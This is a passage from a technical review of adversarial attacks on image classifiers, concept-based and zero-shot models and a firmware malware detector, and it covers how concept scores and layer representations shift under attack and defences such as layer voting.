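$$A(x, y) = \sum_k \theta_{y,k}(x)\,c_k(x)\,\frac{\partial c_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

Under FGSM, the projected maps were only moderately stable, although the cosine similarity of the same explanations in concept space was 0.973. A possible reason is that the formula includes the slope of each concept score, which can change a lot even where the score barely changes. Maps from two established methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, were more stable than the projected maps, while those from a third, Grad-CAM, were consistently unstable.

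Georgiades and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The altered bytes may no longer form a working program, so the attacks test the classifier and are not usable malware. All the results come from one dataset, one random seed and one choice of eight concepts. They also warn that an attacker might manipulate the explanations, so they propose stability only as a diagnostic signal for analysts.

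### Concepts that move while the class stays

In a self-explaining network, the input affects the class by two routes, because the concept scores c and the relevance weights θ both depend on it. In principle, an attack could change the class through the relevance weights alone, leaving every concept score unchanged. It could also change the concept scores while the weights keep the class the same.

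Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, demonstrated the second possibility on images of digits. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts using Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's code. For a picture of a 9, for example, they picked a picture of a 2 and used PGD to bring the 9's concept scores as close as possible to the 2's. The attack's objective also penalised any change in the predicted digit.

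As a baseline, Zheng and colleagues measured the distance from each clean digit's concept scores to those of its nearest neighbours in the same class and in any other class. The neighbours in the same class were much closer. After the attack, a digit was typically closer to some picture of a different digit than clean digits are to their nearest neighbour in their own class. The attack thus made the digit's concepts resemble those of the wrong digit, while the network still gave the right answer.

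The relevance weights θ barely changed, which surprised Zheng and colleagues, who had expected θ to respond as if the network were looking at the other digit. The original stability condition doesn't rule the attack out, because it limits how fast θ changes relative to the concepts c but doesn't limit c itself. The usual stability score divides the change in θ by the change in c, so a larger change in the concepts makes the explanation look more stable.

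A similar problem appeared in PrototypeDL, a network that compares each picture with 15 learned example digits. Its concept scores are the distances to those examples, and its weights are the same for every input. One picture of a 2 was originally closest to an example of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, its closest example was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still classified it as a 2.

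These attacks targeted the concepts directly, with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, which is about 19 times the largest firmware budget if brightness runs from 0 to 1. They show how far concepts can move, and an ordinary attack on the class may well move them less. Still, they make it hard to argue that a self-explaining network's concept scores are stable in general.

### Why a strict bottleneck can't flip on unchanged concepts

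A *concept bottleneck model* closes the second route. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where g turns the input into concept scores and f turns those scores into a class. People usually choose the concepts, such as "curved beak" for birds, in advance and label them in the training pictures. In a strict bottleneck, f receives only the concept scores, and its weights are the same for every input.

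The concept scores are therefore the complete state at that layer, so no attack on the input can flip the output without changing at least one of them.

The change may still be too small for a person to notice. If the model lists "curved beak" as present whenever its score is above 0.5, a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 changes the input to f but not the list. Sinha and colleagues cite evidence that concept scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as information leakage. Developers could prevent such unseen changes by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before f uses it. A flip would then require at least one concept to switch visibly between absent and present.

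*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) calculates how little a model's concept scores must move to change the species it predicts. The models classify 15 species from a standard collection of bird photographs, using 312 yes-or-no attributes as concepts and a linear readout. With essentially the same formula as the bound for a linear readout, the paper reports a smallest flipping displacement of about 0.46 for a normally trained model. Spread evenly over the 312 scores, this would change each by only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to flip the predicted species while switching almost no attributes.

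This number is how far the concepts must move to flip the output. Sridhar doesn't measure how far they move when someone attacks the pixels, and a pixel attack may well move them farther than that.

Sridhar also proposes a defence called SPECTRA, which rewards the model during training for a larger flipping displacement. The abstract claims an increase from 0.46 to over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of at most 2.2%, but the results table doesn't support that combination:

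| Strength of the stability term | Accuracy | Reported flipping displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |

The small loss of accuracy belongs to the setting with a displacement of 14.3. At about 4,250, accuracy is more than ten points lower.

The larger numbers also can't be distances between real concept vectors. All 312 scores lie between 0 and 1, so two lists of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model assigns birds to at least two species, every bird is within that distance of another bird that the model labels differently. Even 14.3 is hard to believe, because it is equivalent to completely reversing about 204 of the 312 attributes.

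One possible cause is in Sridhar's formula, which adds a fixed safety margin to the lead of the correct class and then divides by the difference between the class weights. If training shrinks all the weights and constants together, the boundaries between the classes don't move, but the safety margin divided by the weight difference grows without limit. The model can then get a high robustness score without becoming harder to attack. Sridhar shows two photographs on which the defended model resisted a pixel change that fooled the normal one, but gives no overall accuracy under pixel attacks.

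### Counting switched concepts is a poor measure

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of measuring concept change in bottleneck models. Their image generator had its own adjustable concepts, so they could either add noise to its input or switch chosen concepts on and off before it produced an image. For bird images, they recorded how many of the generator's concepts switched, how far the classifier's concept vector moved, and whether the predicted species changed.

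Output flips tracked the distance moved by the classifier's concept vector more consistently than the number of concepts that switched. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the concepts' different weights, because a change in one heavily weighted concept can flip the output even when changes in several lightly weighted ones don't. The test used random perturbations, so it doesn't directly show how concepts respond to an attack.

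Zhang and colleagues also tried to explain why earlier studies disagree about whether bottlenecks make a classifier more robust. Sinha and colleagues found the concepts easy to manipulate, while a 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues found that some bottleneck models kept higher accuracy than ordinary ones under weak to moderate attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that the first study measured concepts and the second measured class predictions.

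In the researchers' own attacks, the bottleneck model was harder to fool than a standard classifier when the attack changed the generator's input, but easier to fool when it changed the generator's concepts. All of these tests used generated images for which both classifiers initially made the same prediction, so results could differ on real photographs.

### Attacks on zero-shot models

Zero-shot models rely on concepts even more heavily, because they must recognise classes missing from their training pictures. Someone describes each class in advance as a list of concept values, such as "horse-like" and "stripes" for a zebra. The model predicts the concept values of a new picture and chooses the class whose list has the highest cosine similarity with the prediction. This comparison is fixed, and the picture affects the choice of class only through the predicted concept values.

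Peng, Ye and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, 2025) attacked three such models on datasets of animals, birds and scenes. A single step of PGD barely affected them. For example, ReZSL's accuracy on animals absent from its training data fell from 68.0% to 67.2%. Five steps reduced ReZSL's accuracy to zero on all three datasets, and the other two models fell to 0.1% or less.

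Peng and colleagues don't report how far the predicted concepts moved in this attack. But given the fixed comparison, every new error must have come from a changed concept vector. They did measure concept errors in two attacks aimed at the concepts, one free to change the class and one that had to preserve it. These are ReZSL's mean squared errors (times 100) on the unseen classes after ten steps:

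| Collection | Clean | Concept attack, class free to change | Concept attack, class preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1.60 | 4.41 | 2.21 |
| Birds | 0.36 | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| Scenes | 1.09 | 3.74 | 1.45 |

Requiring attacks to preserve the class removed between 75% and 86% of the increase in error. For the other two models, it removed between 56% and 82%. This suggests that in zero-shot models, a large change in the concepts usually comes with a change of class. The attacks on digits could change the concepts more freely, at least partly because a self-explaining network's relevance weights can keep the class the same. Peng and colleagues measured error against each class's official description, so the figures don't directly give the distance between clean and attacked predictions.

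A further test on the same models shows that one number in the readout can cause part of a collapse in accuracy. When both familiar and new classes are possible answers, zero-shot models tend to favour the familiar ones, so developers subtract a fixed penalty from the familiar classes' scores. After five attack steps, ReZSL got every picture of a familiar animal wrong and 37.5% of the pictures of new animals right. When Peng and colleagues changed only the penalty, from 3.8 to 0.8, accuracy on the same attacked pictures became 35.9% for familiar animals and 31.5% for new ones.

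The attacked concept vectors had therefore kept some information about the correct class, but the original penalty made it useless. Peng and colleagues prevented this recovery with a better attack, designed specifically to widen the gap between familiar and new classes. Under that attack, ReZSL got no more than 6% right in either group of animals, even with the best penalty.

Concept scores also change in ordinary image networks. *Concept-SAE* (2025) reads these scores from several layers of existing vision models and treats each one as the probability that a concept is present. At every layer tested, the concept scores had higher entropy, meaning they were less decisive, for images attacked with FGSM than for correctly classified images. Entropy was also higher for unattacked images that the models misclassified, so some of the effect may reflect misclassification in general.

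### Inputs on which concepts and class contradict each other

Other researchers look for inputs on which a classifier's output contradicts the concepts it detects. A red, octagonal traffic sign should be a stop sign, so a classifier that detects "red" and "octagonal" but doesn't output "stop sign" has broken a simple rule. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) proposed attacks that search for such inputs, and Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested them, both in papers titled *Attack logics, not outputs*.

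The method works on ordinary trained classifiers. For each concept, the researchers train a linear probe on a hidden layer. They give every rule a truth value between 0 and 1. In their image experiments, "red and octagonal" takes the lower of the two probe scores, so 0.9 for red and 0.8 for octagonal gives 0.8. The attack follows the gradient that makes the whole rule false. For a stop sign, it must keep both concept scores high while pushing the stop-sign score down.

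An ordinary network allows this because the probes and the readout have separate weights and often use different layers, so an attacker can look for a change that affects one but not the other. The attacker can also do the reverse, breaking the rule that a stop sign has eight sides by switching off the octagon probe while the output remains "stop sign".

Dankworth and Schwalbe proved that the rule adds a restriction to an ordinary attack. Every input that breaks "red and octagonal means stop sign" must also be misclassified, so the set of successful adversarial inputs can only stay the same or shrink. They suggested that standard attacks may often flip the class by switching off concepts such as red. Such a flip wouldn't break the rule, because the rule applies only when both concepts are present.

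The later experiments fit this suggestion but don't confirm it. Dankworth and colleagues tested five network designs on handwritten digits and traffic signs, with a budget of 0.3. Their attack left significantly fewer rules satisfied than PGD did, so contradictions between concepts and class are easier to produce on purpose than by attacking the class alone. But Dankworth and colleagues don't treat the share of satisfied rules as a main measure of success, because a rule also holds when its concept probes never respond, so a classifier that relied entirely on an irrelevant mark could satisfy every rule.

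They tested that problem with a set of traffic signs in which a small coloured rectangle revealed the class. Networks trained on these pictures often did badly on the original ones. Retraining on attacked pictures helped a great deal, and the rule-based attack worked slightly better than PGD in the larger networks. For one vision transformer, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.132 to 0.926 with PGD and to 0.939 with the rule-based attack. Retraining with PGD usually protected better against PGD attacks than retraining with the rule-based attack did.

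Dankworth and colleagues also applied the idea to a language model they had trained to find vulnerable code. They attached probes for five concepts related to memory safety and rewrote programs without changing what the programs do. They kept the rewrites that either flipped the model's verdict or changed whether a rule about those concepts held. Retraining on rewrites that flipped the verdict lowered the average F1 score on normal code from 0.569 to 0.423. Retraining on rewrites selected by the rule gave an average of 0.587, but this gain over the original model is smaller than the variation between the five training runs.

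## Layer-by-layer measurements in image classifiers

Most image classifiers have no built-in concept scores, so researchers compare their raw activations. They run a clean image x and its attacked copy x + δ through the same network and record both states at several depths. If h_L(x) is the state at layer L, the attack has displaced it by

$$\Delta h_L = h_L(x + \delta) - h_L(x)$$

Both states come from the same network, so researchers can compare them feature by feature. In networks with ordinary training, the displacement is usually small in the early layers and very large near the output, which looks quite different from the firmware result.

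### Similarity falls with depth

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked five ImageNet classifiers: VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNet, ResNet18 and ResNet50. They took 50 images from each of eight classes, including taxis, zebras and bananas, and tried to make the classifiers label every image as each of the other seven classes. They used PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. This produced 42,000 attacked images.

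They then calculated the cosine similarity between clean and attacked states at several depths. It fell slowly with depth at first and then faster, which they call a "snowball effect". In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, it came close to 0.2 under the BIM and PGD attacks. If the clean and attacked states have equal length, a cosine of 0.2 means the attack moved the state by about 126% of that length.

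The Carlini-Wagner attack typically changed the internal states less, as its stopping rule would suggest. When Mikriukov and colleagues moved the states further in the direction the attack had pushed them, the network became more confident in the wrong class. PGD and BIM brought that confidence close to 100% without this extra step.

Mikriukov and colleagues don't state their attack budget or give a between-class baseline, so 0.2 might be normal for two unrelated images at that depth. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used CKA and found a similar pattern at known budgets. They ran 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on two small subsets of ImageNet. In normally trained networks, the CKA between representations of clean and attacked images stayed high for up to the first third of the layers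 and fell to nearly zero by the last.

CKA can stay at 1 when an attack swaps whole classes, so a score near zero suggests a less orderly change. Any wrong class counted as a success in these attacks, so two pictures of cats could be classified as a dog and a ship. Pairs of images with similar internal states before the attack would then have dissimilar ones afterwards.

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023) applies CKA to transformers, comparing the pattern of similarities between layers under attack with a clean reference. It also notes that CKA is defined only for a set of inputs, which limits its use for detecting a single attacked image.

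### A few directions that depend on the target class

Mikriukov and colleagues also studied the direction of the displacements in a late layer of each network. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variation. Between 0.3% and 11.5% of the available directions accounted for half of the variation, depending on the network and attack.

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that the displacement consists of a few meaningful directions, but their measurements only partly support this. Under PGD, half of the variation in ResNet50 lay in about 55 of 2,048 directions, but covering 90% required about 485. In ResNet18, covering 90% required about 298 of 512. They don't give the same figures for clean activations, which may be just as concentrated.

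Their next experiment gives stronger evidence because it changes the internal state directly. For each attack, they extracted three main directions from the displacements. If m is one of these directions, with length 1, the part of the displacement that lies along it is (Δh · m)m. They started from the clean state h, added a growing share γ of either the whole displacement or one part of it, and let the remaining layers compute the output:

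$$h + \gamma\,\Delta h \qquad \text{or} \qquad h + \gamma\,(\Delta h \cdot m)\,m$$

The network gives its answer for the clean image at γ = 0, and the whole displacement reproduces the attack at γ = 1. When the attack made the network classify pickup trucks as bananas, either of the two most prominent directions was typically enough to cause the same error, although confidence in "banana" rose more slowly than with the whole displacement. The remaining direction usually made the network more confident in "pickup". Mikriukov and colleagues suspect that this last effect comes from their extraction method, which discards every decrease in activation.

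The directions depended mostly on the target class. For attacks on ResNet50 that aimed at "taxi", the researchers found two large groups of about 20 similar directions each, and these groups included attacks that started from vehicles, animals and fruit. This is unsurprising because they measured the last block, where only an averaging step separates the activations from the linear readout. Any attack can therefore raise the taxi score by moving the activations along the taxi weights, whatever the original image shows.

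### From one class's cluster to another

In neural collapse, which often occurs late in training, a network's final representations of its training images form one tight cluster per class, with the cluster centres as far apart in angle as possible. The readout's weights also line up with these centres, so the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested how attacks affect the clusters. They mainly used CIFAR-10, with a VGG network and a ResNet18, and ran ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Random noise of similar size barely disturbed the clusters. PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, and images with the same true class no longer formed a cluster.

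Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked images by the wrong class the network assigned them. Each group's average state pointed in nearly the same direction as the average for clean images of that class. They describe the attacked states as "leaping" from one cluster to another. The result was the same when they chose the wrong class in advance.

With ten classes, the angle between two clean centres is about 96 degrees (a cosine of −0.11). Su and colleagues contrast this with deviations of roughly 11 degrees for the attacked groups (a cosine of about 0.98). The concept cosines in the firmware study were about as high, but here the attacked groups are similar to the wrong class.

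These are averages. Individual attacked states were more scattered than clean ones, and their lengths varied more. The cluster measurements come from training images, and neural collapse doesn't hold on test images even without an attack.

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that attacks on undefended networks create activations that clean images never produce, rather than imitating clean images of another class. They plotted activations from single positions in each image at four depths of a ResNet50. At the deepest of the four, clean and attacked activations hardly overlapped.

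Both descriptions could be accurate. Su and colleagues compared the directions of group averages, and averaging removes whatever differs from image to image. The representation of an attacked image could therefore point mostly towards "taxi" and still contain a lot of activity that no real taxi image causes. Gorton and Lewis found that the number of active features nearly tripled under PGD, which is consistent with this explanation. But the studies used different networks, data and measures, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

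The results were very different in the early layers. At each layer, Su and colleagues assigned every attacked image to the class whose clean images had the nearest average representation. In early layers of the normally trained networks, this method was right for about 40% of attacked images, compared with 0% for the network's own output and 10% for guessing. Attacked images were also as clustered as clean ones in these layers, although even clean images form only loose clusters there. However, the attacks targeted the network's output, and an attack aimed at the early layers might do better.

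### Where the weakness starts

Siddiqui and Breuel ran retraining experiments that suggest the late layers are not at fault, even if early layers represent attacked images much like the originals. They split VGG and ResNet classifiers into six blocks, reset some blocks to random weights, and retrained only those blocks on attacked images.

On CIFAR-10, retraining the early blocks made the networks much more robust, while retraining only the late blocks did not. In the reverse experiment, which started from a robust network, retraining just the first two blocks on clean images removed the robustness and hardly affected clean accuracy. On full ImageNet, the middle blocks mattered as well.

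Displacement measurements seem to point to the other end of the network. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019) compared FGSM with random noise of the same size in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. In a network with 54 residual blocks in three stages, both kinds of displacement mostly grew during the first two stages, the adversarial kind faster. In the last stage, the random displacements shrank, but the adversarial ones jumped near the end.

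*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) also found the sharpest changes in the later layers. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço plotted clean and attacked images at each layer with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map. They counted an attacked image as overlapping with its original if it was closer to the original than any clean image of another class was. The distance to the nearest other class thus serves as a baseline, though t-SNE distorts distances.

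In the first layers of both CIFAR-10 networks, nearly every attacked image overlapped with its original. In a 28-layer residual network, the share of overlapping images fell most steeply in the last group of blocks and ended near zero. The overlap lasted until later in a network designed by evolutionary search, which had only ten convolutional layers. In that network, the share dropped at one layer and then recovered to nearly 1.

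Valentim and colleagues nevertheless say that the differences "emerge early on", because they contrast the layers that extract features with the final classification step. Siddiqui and Breuel use "early" for the first blocks, so some of the apparent dispute is about what "early" means.

The rest largely disappears if later layers amplify a small early change. Suppose an attack displaces the state by 1% of its length after the first block, and every later block increases the relative displacement by half:

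| Blocks after the first | Displacement | Cosine similarity (equal lengths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99995 |
| 5 | 7.6% | 0.997 |
| 10 | 58% | 0.83 |

The displacement grows by the same factor in each block. The cosine depends on the square of the displacement, so it hardly changes over the first five blocks, and a graph of it would make the attack seem to begin in the second half of the network. Retraining the first block to halve the initial displacement would also halve the final one, if the later blocks kept the same growth factor. Retraining can therefore be used to test where a change of weights prevents a large displacement, whereas layer measurements only locate where the displacement becomes large.

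Rothauge and colleagues offer an explanation for the amplification. For small displacements, a block acts approximately like a table of numbers J that stretches some directions and shrinks others. If the displacement has a component α_k along direction k, and the block multiplies that direction by σ_k, the new displacement has length

$$\|J\,\Delta h\| = \sqrt{\sum_k \alpha_k^2 \sigma_k^2}$$

A block with 100 directions might multiply one of them by 5 and halve the rest. A random displacement of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.1 along the stretched direction, so it shrinks to a length of about 0.7. An adversarial displacement of the same length, with a component of 0.8 along that direction, grows to about 4.

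Something similar happened near the end of Rothauge and colleagues' network. Fewer directions were stretched there than in earlier layers, but the adversarial displacement lined up much more closely with the most stretched one, while random displacements did not. The graphs cover only ten images, and FGSM is a crude attack, but the calculation predicts the displacement's growth from measured quantities.

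Siddiqui and Breuel's own plots also support amplification, showing differences between clean and attacked activations after the first block and larger ones in later blocks. Whether amplification explains their retraining results is less certain, because they plotted networks trained entirely on clean or entirely on attacked images. The plots therefore don't show how displacement grows when only the early blocks are robust. Amplification also doesn't explain why late blocks can't learn to damp the displacement. Perhaps the displacement lies along directions that are necessary for telling clean images apart.

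### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes clean and attacked states much more alike. In Cianfarani and colleagues' robust networks, CKA between the two stayed high through to the output. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports the same for networks trained on labels and for those trained by comparing images. Su and colleagues found that in a robust network, clean and attacked training images cluster around the same centres, although the attacked clusters are looser.

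A network can be robust without forming tidy clusters, however. Su and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on clean images against consistency under attack. These networks fitted the training data equally well but didn't show neural collapse.

When a robust network's representations of clean and attacked images are highly similar, the attack has often failed to change the decision, so similarity alone doesn't show stable representations alongside a vulnerable decision. For example, Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks classified all of their attacked training images correctly. Those cases belong in the top left cell of the earlier table, where the internal state moves little and the attack fails.

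*Not So Robust after All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2024) reports accuracy and similarity for the same networks. It measures similarity with SVCCA, which finds weighted sums of features in the clean and attacked states that correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations. A ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 images with adversarial perturbations of limited Euclidean size had 91% accuracy on clean images.

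| Attack | Budget | Accuracy | SVCCA similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Euclidean, 0.25 | 87% | 0.982 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | Euclidean, 0.25 | 82% | 0.989 |
| FGSM | 0.025 per pixel | 62% | 0.780 |
| FGSM | 0.25 per pixel | 13% | 0.346 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 0.25 per pixel | 6% | 0.532 |

The similarity is very high where most decisions hold and much lower where most flip. A normally trained ResNet50 scored only 0.682 under the same 1,000-step attack. But the relation isn't strict, since PGD flipped more decisions than FGSM at both the Euclidean budget and the largest per-pixel budget while leaving the states more similar.

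Garaev and colleagues conclude that per-pixel attacks disturb representations more than Euclidean ones, but the attack budgets make the comparison unequal. If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.025, the Euclidean size of the change is about 1.39, more than five times the Euclidean budget of 0.25.

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) report in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* that accuracy and representation stability can rank defences in opposite orders, but this comparison also relies on unequal tests. They trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them against one of three single-step attacks. One group lost the least accuracy against the attack each network had trained on, but its internal representations moved the furthest across all three attacks.

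As Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge, that group had the easiest test. Its attack cost an undefended network only 5.5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 23.2 for FGSM at the same nominal budget. When every network faced FGSM at the largest budget, the two measures gave the same order:

| Training | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Displacement, relative to the typical distance between two clean images |
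|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| The weaker attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

The measures still don't change in proportion. Training on the weaker attack reduced displacement by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%.

Cianfarani and colleagues' results may be the most interesting exception. Their robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked ones. If their CKA scores come from test images, as their description suggests, about half of the correct decisions flipped while CKA stayed high. That would resemble the firmware result in a much larger network. But the score combines successful and failed attacks, and CKA can miss changes that affect the readout. Scoring the successful attacks separately, with a measure of change along the class directions, would settle whether this is an exception.

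The link between robustness and similarity probably holds beyond CKA. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared different robust networks and found broadly similar results with other measures, though not in every case. It describes different predictions from similar representations as possible but less likely.

### Why the firmware cosines are so much higher

The concept cosines that Georgiades and colleagues measured stayed near 0.98 while accuracy collapsed, and the feature cosines of an ordinary convolutional network of the same size stayed near 0.99. The firmware detector trained only on clean files, so its high similarity can't be explained by adversarial training, which experiments clearly show raises similarity in image networks.

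The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference between the firmware detector and image networks either. Image networks change least in their early layers and most in the layer that feeds directly into the class scores, which is where the firmware detector's concept scores are.

Attack strength matters within image networks, as the Carlini-Wagner results and Garaev and colleagues' larger budgets show, but it can't easily explain the whole gap. Cianfarani and colleagues measured CKA near zero on ImageNet subsets at 4/255, which was also the largest firmware budget. A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture contains 147 times as many numbers as a firmware image, so an attacker can combine many more small changes. But a CIFAR-10 picture contains only three times as many, and Su and colleagues' attacks still moved those images to the wrong clusters, though at twice the firmware budget.

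Mikriukov and colleagues also set their attacks the harder goal of reaching a chosen wrong class. Making a classifier label an orange as a taxi may require a larger internal change than reaching whichever wrong class is nearest, which was enough in the firmware study. Yet Su, Cianfarani and Valentim and their colleagues all found large changes with attacks that accepted any wrong class. Choosing the target may increase the change, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

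Depth is a more plausible explanation, because a small network has fewer layers in which to amplify a change. Mikriukov and colleagues saw a steeper decline in deeper networks, though their five networks differed in design as well as depth. Ismalej and colleagues' undefended digit networks had only two hidden layers, and they lost most of their accuracy when their states moved by 41% of the typical distance between clean images. Even that figure may be too low, because the method used to map the states links each attacked image to its original, which tends to draw the two together. No experiment here varies the firmware detector's depth, so the role of depth there is conjecture.

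Components shared across inputs could matter even more. CKA uses centred states, as do Su and colleagues' main angles, while the firmware cosines appear to use raw ones. Mikriukov and colleagues' cosines fell to 0.2 even though the states weren't centred, so a large shared component can't have dominated those states. In the firmware detector, clean benign and malicious files might already have very similar concept scores, but this too is conjecture until someone measures the between-class baseline.

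## Reading the original class out of an attacked network

Cosine similarity and CKA measure how much an attack changes a network's internal states, but not whether the original class can still be read from them. Researchers can test this by training a new readout on the clean states and checking whether it still predicts the original class from the attacked ones.

The new readout's accuracy on attacked inputs needs to be compared with its accuracy on clean inputs and with chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. The clean baseline matters because if the readout was mostly wrong before the attack, its accuracy can't fall much. Low accuracy on attacked inputs is harder to interpret than high accuracy, because it shows only that this readout fails, and another might still succeed.

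### Probes at every layer

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, ran this test on ResNet152, a very deep image classifier. They froze a version trained on ImageNet and trained a separate linear probe at each layer to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then altered 128 images by at most 8/255 so that the network's final readout gave a wrong class.

On clean images, the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer. On attacked images, accuracy was only slightly lower than on clean ones, except in the very last layers. The probability of the attacker's class rose only in those last layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan conclude that the intermediate states keep the character of the original class, so a picture of a dog that the classifier labels as a car still produces mostly dog-like intermediate states.

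In the early layers, this is roughly what the displacement measurements would predict. An attack usually moves an early state by a small fraction of its length, so a probe there is unlikely to change its output. Early probes are also less accurate on clean images, so their stability is weaker evidence that the original class survives. The later intermediate layers provide better evidence, because probes read the class more accurately there and the attack still had little effect on them. Su and colleagues also found that early layers keep some of their class clusters under attack, which supports the same conclusion.

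Fort and Lakshminarayanan next attacked the probes one at a time, at several layers from the first to the last, using 512 images per layer. Accuracy fell to 0 at the attacked layer, but attacks on early, middle or late probes mainly affected other probes in the same part of the network.

An attack can fool an early probe completely and still leave the later layers correct, even though the network computes every later state from the attacked one. This is possible because the probe can use parts of the state that the later layers ignore. Suppose the later layers use only the first number in a state, which is positive for class A and negative for class B. On clean images the second number always matches the first, so a probe learns to add the two. An attack that changes the state from (1, 1) to (1, −3) changes the probe's sum from 2 to −2 but doesn't affect the later layers.

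The experiment therefore also shows that a linear probe can fail at a layer even when the attack hasn't erased the class from it. If the probe at layer 10 is wrong on every attacked image but the final layers are still usually right, layer 10 must still contain enough information to identify the class, assuming that the recorded state includes everything the later layers read.

### Shapes and colours in CLIP

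A small exploratory experiment with CLIP applied the same idea to concepts. The researchers built a classifier for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables on top of CLIP's image encoder. At each layer, they trained probes for simple properties such as "yellow" and "sphere". They then used repeated FGSM steps to make the classifier label a lemon as a tomato.

In the last layer, the probe for "ovaloid", the shape of a lemon, gradually switched off during the attack, and the probe for "sphere" switched on. In the first layer and a middle layer, the sphere probe didn't change. When the researchers instead attacked a lemon to make the network classify it as a banana, the probe for "yellow" stayed the same in all three layers.

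These are preliminary results from a few pictures, and the researchers weren't confident that their probes measured the intended concepts. The sphere probe worked better in later layers even on clean images, which they thought might be an artefact of how they labelled the pictures. Its weaker performance in early layers weakens the main finding, because a probe that can barely detect spheres may give much the same answer before and after an attack.

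Another reason the yellow result is ambiguous is that lemons and bananas are both usually yellow, so the probe would stay on whether the state had kept the lemon's colour or had become entirely that of a banana. An unripe, green lemon would be a better test. If the attack switched the yellow probe on, the state would be taking on the usual properties of bananas, including some that the picture doesn't have.

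### A vote among the layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the disagreement between layers as a defence. If an attack on the final answer leaves most of the intermediate probes correct, a classifier could take a vote among the probes, and the attacker would have to fool many layers with the same small change to the input.

A simple average of the layers' scores doesn't work well, because one layer with extreme scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose four layers each give "cat" a score of 3 and "dog" a score of 1, and an attack makes a fifth layer give "cat" 0 and "dog" 20. The averages are 2.4 for "cat" and 4.8 for "dog", so the attack succeeds by fooling one layer.

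Fort and Lakshminarayanan's alternative, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so each layer's top class scores 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes one of each class's highest scores, such as the third highest, and picks the class for which this is largest. In the example, the third-highest score is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so the answer remains "cat".

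The full defence has two more parts. The network receives each picture at four resolutions at once, with random noise and small shifts, and the strongest version combines several networks or several saved copies of one. These are the reported accuracies under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

| Version of the defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
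|---|---|---|
| One multi-resolution network, no vote | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| One network with a vote among its layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three saved copies from one training run, no layer votes | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| Three separately trained networks, each with a layer vote | 71.9% | 48.2% |

The 71.9% was close to the best published results, and the 48.2% was about 5 points above the previous best on CIFAR-100, all without adversarial training. But the third row shows that combining saved copies did nearly as well without any layer votes, so the two figures are fairly weak evidence about the layers. The CIFAR-10 figures also come from only 128 pictures, so each picture accounts for about 0.8 points.

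The same results table lists lower accuracies for the last attack in the sequence, 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. The defence uses randomness, so it may have classified some pictures correctly on a second pass after getting them wrong during the attack. At 37.3%, the defence would be behind the previous best on CIFAR-100.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tried the layer vote on an ordinary ResNet152 without the extra resolutions, which is the cleanest test of how much the disagreement between layers helps. Attacks of size about 3/255 reduced the accuracy of both the network's final output and a plain average of the layers to zero. CrossMax still classified some images correctly at 5/255, a real improvement but well short of the usual 8/255.

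### A stronger attack on the vote

These accuracies may be too high, because AutoAttack can miss adversarial images and standard attacks are known to struggle against combined classifiers. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) had already reported in *MORA* that state-of-the-art attacks can seriously overestimate the robustness of such defences.

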